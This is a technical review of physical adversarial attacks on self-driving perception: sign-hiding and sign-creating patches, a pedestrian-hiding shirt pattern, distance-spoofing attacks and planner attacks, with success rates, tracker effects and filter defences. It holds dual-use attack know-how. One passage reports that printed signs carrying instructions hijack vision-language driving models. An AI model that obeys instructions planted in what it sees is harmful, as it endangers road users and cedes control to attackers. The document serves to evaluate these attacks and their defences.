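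### Making a sign appear

In an appearing attack, the attacker instead raises the score of a box that contains no object. *DPatch* (2018) extended the idea of salience from classifiers to detectors by training a patch to stand out more than the real objects in the scene.

Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of a small pattern on a cupboard and an office wall. From within 10 feet (3 metres), YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They called these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack.

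Zhao and colleagues designed a poster 60 centimetres square to make YOLO v3 detect a false object from both near and far. YOLO v3 has separate parts for large, medium and small objects, and the part for small objects is the easiest to fool because it relies on the fewest pixels. From far away the whole poster looks like a small object, while from close up only its centre does. They therefore put one pattern in the centre for short distances and a second across the whole poster for long ones. On a cloudy day, YOLO v3 detected the false object in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres.

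Distance affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because a real sign is easier to recognise from close up. The appearing attack was generally less effective at longer distances, because the camera has to capture the pattern clearly for the detector to register an object. On a sunny day, reflections made its success rate drop quickly beyond 15 metres.

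Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres for a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road. Their hiding attack was strongest at about that distance, where such a car would need to brake.

### Hiding people

A patch can hide a person in the same way if the loss targets "person" instead of "stop sign". Zhang's review of earlier work describes a printed patch by Thys and colleagues that hid people from YOLOv2. They optimized it with the same averaging over angles, distances and lighting as the stop-sign attacks.

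People are harder to hide with a printed patch than signs are. Stop signs are flat and nearly identical, so one pattern fits them all. A pattern for people has to work on bodies of different shapes in different poses, and on a T-shirt it also folds and stretches as the wearer walks.

A patch that fools YOLOv2 may not fool newer detectors. Zhang reports that many older patches no longer worked on later versions because the networks' design had changed so much, so he optimised a new patch for YOLOv5. His stop-sign results show that a new design doesn't make a detector safe, but an attacker has to repeat the optimisation for it.

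Wearing such a pattern near traffic mainly endangers the wearer, so these patches are more obviously useful for avoiding surveillance cameras than for attacking cars.

### Changing a measured distance

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. If the distance to that vehicle comes from a camera, an attacker can leave the vehicle visible and change only the distance. The network's output is now a number of metres, and the attacker maximises its average:

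E over i of [d̂(xᵢ′)]

Here d̂ is the estimated distance and xᵢ′ is a frame with the pattern on the back of the vehicle ahead. A single camera can't measure distance directly, so the network has to infer it from cues such as how large the vehicle looks and where it meets the road. The pattern can disturb the learned features that the network uses to turn these cues into metres, even though it doesn't change the vehicle's size in the image.

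CAP, a digital attack on adaptive cruise control, has this effect. It changes the camera data while the car is driving, so its results don't show that a pattern printed on a lorry would work equally well.

A hiding attack fails unless it pushes the detection score below a threshold. A distance attack has no such threshold, so every extra metre of error helps the attacker. The tracker's tolerance for a few missed frames doesn't protect against a distance attack, because the detector still detects the vehicle in every frame.

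Suppose the 34.45-metre error from the OpenPilot tests made a vehicle 20 metres ahead seem 54.45 metres away, while the car was gaining on it at 10 metres per second. The true time to collision would be 2 seconds, but the software would calculate 5.4 seconds and might not brake yet.

### Patches along the edge of a sign

People easily notice stickers across the middle of a sign. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed a patch called TSEP that covers only a thin ring around the sign's edge, on average less than 10% of the image. The ring doesn't cover the numbers and symbols that drivers read, and extra terms in the loss keep its colour and texture close to the sign's.

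They tested it on four networks that classify Chinese traffic signs. The digital results in the table are each attack's best in 100 rounds of training. For the physical test, they printed signs with patches designed for just one of the networks, GTSRB-CNN, and photographed them with a phone.

| Network | Digital attack, white-box | Printed patch designed for GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 84.09% | 78.3% |
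| MobileNetV3 | 91.95% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18 | 89.23% | 46.7% |
| ResNet50 | 80.08% | 51.7% |

In roughly half of the photos, the printed patches fooled three networks they weren't designed for. The networks classified all the matching photos of unaltered signs correctly, so the patches caused these errors. But Ji and colleagues printed the patches that had transferred best in their digital tests, so the results look better than a typical patch's would.

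The test conditions were also far easier for the attack than those on a road. The signs were on A4 paper, and the phone was 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. If a printed sign was 20 centimetres wide, at 1.5 metres it looked as large as a 60-centimetre road sign at 4.5 metres, which is too close for a car at normal speed to stop. Even over this short range, the success rate fell as the distance grew. Ji and colleagues also cropped each photo to the sign before classifying it, so no detector had to find the sign first. The 2017 tests on detectors showed that fooling a classifier in this way doesn't guarantee fooling a detector.

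### What weakens a patch

Attacks often lose the most effectiveness when the target model changes. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers fooled YOLO v2 in 63.5% of outdoor frames but Faster R-CNN in only 18.9%, even though the Faster R-CNN test counted only detections with at least 80% confidence, which should have made the sign easier to hide. Transfer can work much better, and Zhao and colleagues report a best-case success rate of 72% outdoors on detectors they hadn't optimised against.

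Long distances and sharp viewing angles remove detail from both the pattern and the sign. Eykholt and colleagues found that their attack failed when poor light, distance or angle left only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering visible. Zhao and colleagues' stickers, however, worked better from far away and from the side. YOLO v3 detected the unaltered sign almost as well from wide angles as from narrower ones, so the stickers caused most of the missed detections there. Zhao and colleagues had optimised their stickers for a wider range of views, which may explain the difference. Stickers can also fail at very close range. When Eykholt and colleagues' camera got so close that part of the sign left the picture, YOLO v2 often detected the sign again because the stickers were no longer fully in view.

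Light can matter even more than distance. In Zhang's simulation, the patch reduced YOLOv5's confidence in the stop sign by about 70% in sunshine but only 38% in rain. Both figures are for a location where the sun shone directly on the sign. The table shows the reduction in confidence there and at two other locations, along with the effect of a patch of random noise.

| Position of the sun | Patch, sunny | Noise, sunny | Patch, rain | Noise, rain |
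|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shining on the sign | 69% | 33% | 38% | 29% |
| To the side | 16% | 12% | 22% | 5% |
| Behind the sign | 7% | 3% | 9% | 3% |

With the sun behind the sign, the patch was in shadow and had almost no effect. At the first location in rain, it did only slightly better than random noise, so most of that 38% came simply from covering part of the sign. Zhang averaged only ten frames for each condition, so small differences between these numbers could be due to chance. A drop in mean confidence is also not a miss rate, because a detector can still report a sign at lower confidence.

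### An altered sign in glare and fog

Bad weather makes both the patch and the sign harder to see. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST studied patches and bad weather together in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. In the CARLA simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five recent detectors, including YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and RT-DETR, processed the camera images. The researchers averaged the five confidence scores and required a mean of at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needed to stop on a dry road.

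The detectors easily passed the test with a plain sign in clear weather. The table shows their results after the researchers changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour.

| Distance to the altered sign | Clear weather | Sun glare | Fog and low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.55 m | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 19.55 m | 0.60 | 0.82 | – |
| 16.55 m | 0.42 | 0.40 | – |
| Final recovery to high confidence | about 8 m | about 8 m | 11–12 m |

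All three cases failed the test. Glare made little difference at the stopping distance, and at 19.55 metres the detectors' confidence was higher with glare than without it. However, the glare scene is strange because its sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, which the same paper elsewhere treats as night.

Fog and low sun together reduced confidence almost to zero. The published case doesn't include an unaltered sign in the same fog, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the alteration. The fog alone may have caused most of it, since Vassilev and colleagues found in a separate set of 972 scenarios that fog and darkness were the most harmful weather conditions.

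An ordinary obstruction could lower detection confidence more than altering the sign did. When a parked ambulance covered part of an unaltered stop sign in clear weather, mean confidence at the stopping distance was close to zero, compared with 0.40 for the altered sign. In a test with a real vehicle at 25 mph, a person stood partly in front of the sign, and none of the detectors found the sign before the car reached its stopping distance of 19 metres.

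A mean confidence of 0.40 could come from five detectors that all scored near 0.40, or from two that scored near 1 and three that detected nothing. A car with a single detector might do much better or much worse than the average. Many systems also act on a confidence well below 0.75. The altered signs in the study came from existing literature, so the results are closer to a transfer attack than to a white-box attack on these five detectors.

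## When does a fooled detector make the car drive wrongly?

A patch on a stop sign makes the car run the sign only if the sign is missing from the tracker's list when the car has to start braking. In a simulator study, several well-known patches hid stop signs in roughly half of all frames but never caused a violation. Patches optimised for the stretch of road where braking has to start made the car overrun the stop line in most runs. Some newer systems go straight from camera images to a planned path, and a patch can change that path without having to fool a tracker.

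### The tracker and the braking distance

A common type of tracker adds an object to its list after H detections in a row and deletes it after R misses in a row. Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, according to Wang and colleagues, while the open-source driving system Autoware.AI uses 3 and 5. One research tracker uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames per second, six misses take 0.3 seconds, and a car at 35 mph travels 4.7 metres in that time. Forty misses take 2 seconds and 31 metres, so a patch would have to hide the sign over a much longer stretch of road before that tracker dropped it.

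The sign needs to be on the list before the car reaches its braking distance. With speed v and deceleration a, this distance is

d = v² ÷ 2a

A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop (15.6² ÷ 12). Wang and colleagues treat 6 metres per second squared as the maximum deceleration and 3.4 as a safe, gentler one.

| Speed | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Braking distance at 3.4 m/s² |
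|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

Wang and colleagues argue that detections inside the braking distance hardly matter, because a car that hasn't begun to brake by then can no longer stop in time. This assumes that a car already braking will keep braking even if the tracker loses the sign. Very long distances don't matter either, because the detector can't find even an unaltered sign there. A hiding attack therefore has to work between these two limits, in what they call the system-critical range.

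### Stop-sign patches that caused no violations

Wang and colleagues tested stickers designed by Eykholt and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, as well as a 2022 attack called FTE. They printed full-size stop signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided these distances into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each one.

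The driving took place in a simulator called SVL. The researchers took the simulator's perfect detections of the stop sign and, at each distance, randomly deleted the same share that the real detector had missed. The tracker, planner and controllers then used the remaining detections. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and a run counted as a violation if the car went past the stop line.

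| Attack | Detector | Sign missed, average of nine ranges | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues' stickers | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues' stickers | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

In every run, the tracker had registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance. For example, the car needs 15 metres to stop at 30 mph. With Zhao and colleagues' stickers on the sign, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. If misses are independent, the chance of it missing six frames in a row, starting at any given frame, is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

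Eykholt and colleagues' stickers also had less effect in this test than the 71.2% miss rate suggests, because the plain sign's miss rate, averaged in the same way, was 66.4%. In five of the nine ranges, from 20 to 45 metres, YOLOv2 couldn't detect the plain sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one. The stickers lowered the detection rate only within 10 metres, which is shorter than the braking distance at all three speeds.

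The simulation is also limited because it deleted each detection independently of the others. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance of six misses in a row from a given frame is 4.7%. On a real road, a shadow or a bad angle could cause the same 60% of misses in one unbroken run, and the tracker would drop the sign. Independent deletion may therefore make the car look safer than it is when the detector usually recognizes the sign despite the patch. When the patch nearly always works, independent deletion has the opposite effect, because the few remaining detections rarely come four in a row.

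### Patches optimised for the braking point

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways, and called the result SysAdv. First, they changed which sign sizes the attacker practises on during the optimisation. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with a width of

s = fL ÷ D

where f is the focal length in pixels. A car at constant speed covers the same distance in every frame, so the number of frames in which the sign has a size close to s is proportional to 1/s². Suppose the sign is 40 pixels wide at 40 metres. It grows to 80 pixels at 20 metres and 160 pixels at 10 metres. Sizes from 80 to 160 pixels make up two thirds of the whole range of sizes, but the car sees them for only one third of the journey from 40 to 10 metres. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally often and so spent much of their effort on close-up views that last only a moment.

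The second change was to optimise the patch only for sign sizes in the system-critical range, because a pattern that has to work at every size is harder to find. In a simulated test against YOLOv2, a patch optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 70.5% of frames on average, while one optimised for 30 to 416 pixels hid it in 51.9%. The patch optimised for the wider range worked well at 4 to 5 metres but not at all between 10 and 15 metres.

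Wang and colleagues printed the redesigned patches, filmed them in the same way and repeated the simulated drives.

| Detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

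On average, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The new mix of sizes alone produced violations in only 20% of runs, and the narrower range alone in 28%. The average miss rate for YOLOv5 rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, still below the 71.2% for the original stickers on YOLOv2, which caused no violations. The miss rate over a whole approach is therefore a poor predictor of whether the car will stop.

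The YOLOv5 results also show why the same patch becomes more dangerous as the car goes faster. The patch hid the sign in 93% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, 47% between 15 and 20 metres, and only 4% between 10 and 15 metres. A car at 25 mph can wait until about 10 metres to brake, so it usually detected the sign in time. This patch caused no violations at that speed, and the 10% in the table comes from a version with a smoother pattern. A car at 35 mph has to brake at 20 metres, before the detector can find the sign reliably.

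Gentler braking has a similar effect because it lengthens the braking distance. At 35 mph with braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, even the original FTE patch caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. At 6 metres per second squared, it caused none with either tracker's settings. The 0% result therefore depends on the car braking late and hard. However, the braking formula alone would predict violations in nearly every gentle-braking run, so other details of the simulated car must have mattered too.

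Wang and colleagues left YOLOv2 above 25 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph out of the results because they included only speeds at which the car always stopped for a plain sign. This doesn't fit with their first experiment, in which they list no violations for plain signs at any of the three speeds. It is hard to see how a car with YOLOv2 could stop from 35 mph, since it needs 20 metres to stop and the detector didn't find plain signs more than 20 metres away.

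### Pedestrians

The zero-violation result doesn't hold for pedestrians. Wang and colleagues also tested an existing adversarial T-shirt pattern in the simulator, and the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs. Their redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. The table lists collision rates for the original pattern first, then the redesigned one.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
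| 25 mph | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

These results probably overstate the danger from a real T-shirt. The researchers added the pattern to real video digitally, so printing couldn't degrade it. They also give no collision rate for pedestrians in plain clothes, and a car with YOLOv2 might have hit some of them even without the pattern. The comparison between the two patterns is more reliable, because the researchers tested both with the same detectors and simulated car.

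The simulated car also had no LiDAR to detect the pedestrian's body and no separate emergency braking function. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a LiDAR cross-check in future work.

### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed patches on four production cars because a simulator can't show how a commercial system works inside. The cars came from a list of five 2023 and 2024 models by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested or which results belong to which car, so they call the cars C1 to C4.

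The researchers had no access to the cars' networks, so these were transfer attacks. They used the same three attack methods as the simulator study and optimised each on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both. That gives five pairs of car and sign, and six patches for each pair make 30 combinations. A person drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

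In 28 of the 30 combinations, the patch had no effect in any of the three runs. In the other two, Eykholt and colleagues' attack optimised on Faster R-CNN and Zhao and colleagues' attack optimised on YOLOv5 hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the three original papers. FTE had the highest transfer rate in its original paper, 89.8%, and had reportedly fooled an unnamed production car, but it failed in every run here.

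The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% exists partly because the studies counted different things. The original papers counted frames, while Wang, Xie and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign and considered an attack successful only if the dashboard failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Three runs per combination is also a small sample. A patch that worked 63% of the time would still fail every run in about 1 of every 20 sets of three. Together, the 84 failed runs are good evidence that these patches rarely work on these cars in these conditions, but they don't rule out a moderate success rate for any single patch.

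The low speed probably made the attacks harder. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign, and at 5 mph that distance takes 22 seconds. At 30 mph it takes less than 4 seconds, so the system would have far fewer frames in which to detect the sign.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They added up all the sales of the five brands, although they tested one model each from only four of them. The figure therefore reflects the brands' market share more than the number of cars that share the tested software.

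Because a person was driving, the tests don't show whether any of the cars would have run the stop sign on its own. If a car only displays signs to the driver, hiding a stop sign from its detector only removes a reminder.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues also found that some of the cars keep a sign in memory for much longer than ordinary trackers, which typically discard an object within 3 seconds. They showed a sign to a parked car for 1 or 3 seconds, removed it, waited up to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory every time.

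The researchers call this spatial memorisation. Once the system has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position, and clears the entry only when the car passes that position. This is useful for speed limits, because a new limit applies from the sign onwards. C2 to C4 displayed the limit only as the car drove past the sign, even though they had detected the sign earlier.

With such a memory, the R misses no longer matter, because the patch can't remove the sign from memory once it has been detected. A hiding attack therefore has to prevent the first successful detection. This would make many published patches useless, since the detector tends to find the sign at some point during the approach despite them.

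Spatial memorisation doesn't explain the differences between individual cars, however. C1 resisted every patch without showing any sign of it, while C2, which did memorise signs, was the only car the patches fooled. The cars' detectors must differ in other ways, but Wang, Xie and colleagues say they can't identify the cause without access to the software. Maps probably don't explain the failed attacks, because no map would include signs the researchers had just put up on a car park roof.

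### Why hiding is harder than appearing

Spatial memorisation makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could store the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once, because the system then remembers the false sign.

Suppose the system needs t seconds to store a sign and the car approaches at speed v from a distance d. The system then has m = d ÷ vt chances. If the attack succeeds with probability fᵢ at chance i, and the chances are independent, the probabilities for the whole approach are

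P(hiding) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

A car at 30 mph covers the last 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If it needs 0.11 seconds, or about two frames, to store a sign, it has 20 chances to do so. A patch with a 90% probability of hiding the sign at each chance hides it all 20 times with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A poster with only a 10% probability of creating a false sign at each chance does so at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

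These numbers depend heavily on t, which Wang, Xie and colleagues couldn't measure exactly. Their tests show only that one second is enough. If the system needs the full second, it has about two chances, and the same patches succeed 81% and 19% of the time.

The chances are also probably not independent. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, with the same print and light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 chances had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. The true success rate probably lies between the 12% above and 90% for the hiding attack, and between 10% and the 88% above for the appearing attack.

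The two successful attacks on C2 support the same conclusion. At 5 mph, the car had up to 22 seconds to detect the sign, which is at least 22 chances at one second each. If a patch had a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time, independently of the other times, it would have succeeded in all three runs in fewer than one in 1,000 three-run tests. Either these patches hid the sign almost perfectly, or the misses were strongly correlated.

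Even so, appearing is never the harder of the two when the success rates are equal, because an attack that succeeds at every chance has also succeeded at least once. This holds whether or not the chances are independent.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used their version of the formulas to re-score published attacks, averaging over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. In white-box tests, Eykholt and colleagues' hiding attack succeeded in 56.8% of frames but an estimated 6.6% of approaches. The corresponding rates were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack. Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack worked in about a third as many frames as their hiding attack, but its estimated success rate was 87.6%.

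The formulas also change which improvements to an attack seem worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues nested one pattern inside another on a poster, which raised the share of successful frames from under 70% to over 80%. By the new measure, the simpler poster already succeeded in 98.2% of approaches, so the second pattern could add less than 2 percentage points.

These are all calculations that assume independence. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the production cars, so the 87.6% does not measure the chance of making one of those cars display a false stop sign.

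### Driving agents without a tracker

End-to-end networks may have no tracker to delay the effect of a patch. They often output either driving commands or waypoints, which are points that the car should pass through over the next few seconds. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three such systems from the CARLA Leaderboard, a research competition for driving software. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, which a PID controller turns into steering and throttle. Rails outputs commands directly.

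The attackers knew each agent's network but not the rest of its software. They drove the agent through one location in the simulator several times, recorded the images and optimised a patch for a surface there. For a stopping attack on an agent that predicts waypoints (xᵢ, yᵢ), they minimised

Σ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

The car's own position is (0, 0), so this sum is smallest when every waypoint lies exactly where the car already is.

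A patch on the road stopped all three agents. The researchers repeated the test three times with TCP and got the same result. TCP didn't stop for a patch of Gaussian noise in the same place, or for a patch they had optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting. So the car was reacting to the particular pattern, not just to an odd rectangle on the road.

Steering attacks failed against both TCP and NEAT. On a straight road, the patches made TCP's network predict waypoints to the left, towards the opposite lane, but the car stayed in its lane. Both agents compare the predicted direction with the direction of the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards the GPS point if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, the same kind of patch made the car leave its lane. With NEAT's rules off, the patch still failed, probably because NEAT's PID controller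 smoothed out the change. Wong and colleagues calculate that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

The GPS rule stopped one attack and not the other because it checks only direction. A path that points the right way but ends after a few centimetres doesn't break the rule, so nothing in the software overrode the false command to stop.

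The stopping attacks succeeded under very favourable conditions. Wong and colleagues optimised each patch for the place where they used it. They also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so its colours didn't fade in the sun or darken in shadow as a printed patch's would. Zhang's patch against YOLOv5 lost almost all its effect when the sun was behind the sign, and a real patch on the road could fail in the same way.

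### Planners that choose from a list of paths

Many recent end-to-end planners start with a fixed list of possible paths. A network scores each path using the camera images, and the planner follows the highest-scoring one. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studied four such planners. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 typical paths and refines them before scoring. The other three are versions of GTRS, which score between 4,096 and 16,384 fixed paths. None of the four checks afterwards whether the chosen path is physically safe.

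Such a planner can switch abruptly from a safe path to a dangerous one when their scores barely change. Suppose it gives a score of 5.0 to a path that slows behind the car ahead and 4.8 to one that continues at full speed. An attacker only has to lower the first score by a little over 0.1 and raise the second by the same amount to make the car continue at full speed.

Choosing the highest-scoring path is an all-or-nothing step, so the attacker has no gradient to show which small pixel changes would help. Bouzidi and colleagues instead optimised a weighted average of all the paths, in which higher-scoring paths count for more. Their attack, DERAIL, pushes this average towards driving straight ahead too fast, drifting sideways or braking suddenly.

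The patch in these tests was a pattern digitally placed on the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres ahead. It was half the vehicle's width and height in the image, so it covered about a quarter of the vehicle's area there. The table shows how often the planned path brought the time to collision below a safe threshold.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
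| GTRS-DP | 9.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%. Random texture had no systematic effect across the four planners, although it made DiffusionDrive slightly worse. A small part of the 22.8% may therefore come from covering part of the vehicle. The optimised patch hardly affected GTRS-DP, but GTRS-DP was also the least safe planner without the patch.

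According to their appendix, Bouzidi and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each driving log, a continuous recording of a single drive. They call the patch universal, but each one only had to work across the scenes of its own drive, which is much easier than fooling the planner on any street. They also had white-box access to each planner.

One log provides too few results to conclude much. DiffusionDrive's collision rate in that log doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%, but these percentages match 2 and 4 collisions in only 12 scenes. The random patch produced a rate of 25%, which would be 3 collisions.

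NAVSIM, the benchmark in this study, moves a simulated car along the chosen path but doesn't create new camera images as it moves, so the planner chooses a path only once. A real car would choose a new path many times per second and might correct a bad choice in the next frame, but the patch would still be in view, so the planner might repeat the mistake. Only a closed-loop test could show which happens more often.

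Bouzidi and colleagues also altered the front camera's whole image, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. An attack that only tried to disturb the network's internal features as much as possible left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0%. DERAIL raised it to 38.4% with the same limit on pixel changes. As with the stop signs, only the attack aimed at the driving outcome made the car drive dangerously.

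Planners that use a vision-language model are open to a different kind of attack, called CHAI, in which the model follows an instruction on a printed sign, such as "Turn left". According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, these signs succeeded in 81.8% of tests on the driving model DriveLM and in over 87% of physical tests with a small robot vehicle.

### Does removing the tracker remove a safeguard?

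A planner that scores each image afresh lacks a tracker's safeguard against brief errors. A tracker with R = 6 keeps a confirmed sign on its list through five missed frames, while such a planner could change its path after one. End-to-end networks that use several past frames may learn a similar tolerance, but nobody has set that tolerance to a known number of frames.

A tracker protects much less against an attack that lasts. The redesigned stop-sign patches worked because they hid the sign for so long that the tracker didn't list it in time. TCP and NEAT have no tracker but still kept to their lanes, because a GPS-based rule overrode the network.

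No study here compares the same network and the same patch with and without a tracker. The stop-sign tests used distant signs and older detectors, while the DERAIL patches covered much of a vehicle only a few metres ahead. The greater danger in the DERAIL tests could come from the missing tracker, the larger patch or the shorter distance.

In all the successful attacks on end-to-end systems, no part of the software checked the relevant error without relying on the attacked network. TCP and NEAT had a check on direction but none on unnecessary stops. Two of the GTRS planners estimate the risk of collision for each path, but they do so from camera features that the attacker has already changed. In the whole-image attack, GTRS-Dense's collision rate still rose from 7.9% to 25.8%. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding a non-neural geometric check between the planner's choice and the controls.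 This check would need to get other vehicles' positions from a source that the patch can't corrupt, which a camera-only car doesn't have.

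## Does filtering the camera image remove noise and patches?

Simple image filters remove much of the Gaussian noise in a camera frame but do little against a patch designed for printing. Methods that redraw the whole image do better against both but can take up to two seconds per frame. Most of these results come from attacks designed against an unfiltered network, and an attacker who knows about the filter can often get around it.

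### What a median filter does

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. With a 3×3 window, it sorts nine values and takes the fifth. In an evenly coloured part of the image, where the nine pixels differ only because of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the fifth value has a standard deviation of about 0.41σ. Noise with σ = 25 therefore shrinks to about 10.

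Taking the mean of the nine pixels would shrink the noise further, to σ/3, but it would also blur edges. Next to a boundary between black and white, a window might contain six black pixels (0) and three white ones (255). Their mean is 85, a dark grey, but their median is 0, so the median filter keeps the edge sharp.

The figure of 0.41σ is too low for a real car. Camera processing gives neighbouring pixels similar errors, and the median of nine similar errors is about as large as the errors themselves.

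A patch is much harder to filter out. If it covers 60×60 pixels, the 3×3 window lies entirely inside the patch for 3,364 of its 3,600 pixels (93%), so the filter only replaces patch colours with other patch colours. Removing the whole patch would take an 85×85 window, so that background pixels outnumber patch pixels even at the patch's centre. That window would also erase a stop sign of the same size as the patch.

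A small filter window can still damage a patch's pattern. A three-by-three window erases a line one pixel wide, which fills only three of its nine pixels, but keeps a line two pixels wide, which fills six. Patches designed for printing tend to have coarse patterns, so they should lose little detail.

### Rounding, resizing and redrawing

Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. With 8 levels instead of 256, all values from 96 to 127 become the same number. An attack that changes a pixel from 110 to 118 has no effect, but a change from 125 to 133 crosses into the next level and grows from 8 to 32. If pixel values are spread evenly within each level, three quarters of changes of 8 disappear and the rest become four times as large, so the average change stays the same. Rounding barely alters a patch that turns white pixels black.

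Randomisation resizes the image by a random factor, pads its border or adds random noise. This can break an attack that depends on exact pixel positions. A road-sign patch is less sensitive to these changes because it has usually been designed to work on average across many positions and sizes. Resizing can also distort distance estimates from a single camera, since a vehicle shrunk to 90% of its size looks about 11% farther away.

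Diffusion restoration uses a neural network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. A common version first adds noise on purpose:

xₜ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here x is the camera image, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and ᾱ sets how much of each goes into the mix. With ᾱ = 0.8 and pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, or about 57 on the 0-to-255 scale. That masks an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8. The network then removes the noise step by step and, ideally, the attack with it. But the light and dark areas of a patch can differ by 255, so they remain visible under the noise, and the network may redraw them as part of the scene.

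Adding more noise would hide the patch but also the sign. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) calls the approach fundamentally flawed because it adds equally strong noise to every pixel, including unattacked ones.

### Stop signs

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared all four methods on YOLOv8, which was used to detect stop signs, and on OpenPilot's Supercombo network, which estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead. Their attacks included Gaussian noise, the RP2 patch method, FGSM and Auto-PGD. FGSM changes each pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the network's error, and Auto-PGD repeats this in many smaller steps. The table shows YOLOv8's mAP50 in per cent.

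| Attack | No filter | Median | Bit depth | Randomisation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 70.49 | 94.64 | 70.17 | 82.95 | 99.45 |
| FGSM | 72.65 | 85.49 | 74.04 | 75.58 | 97.81 |
| Auto-PGD | 95.09 | 98.84 | 93.82 | 93.37 | 99.50 |
| RP2 | 88.97 | 89.54 | 88.97 | 87.39 | 93.74 |

Median blurring recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise but hardly helped against RP2, where recall fell slightly, from 83.77% to 83.56%. Diffusion was the only filter that clearly helped against RP2. It raised recall to 89.95%, so YOLOv8 still missed about one sign in ten.

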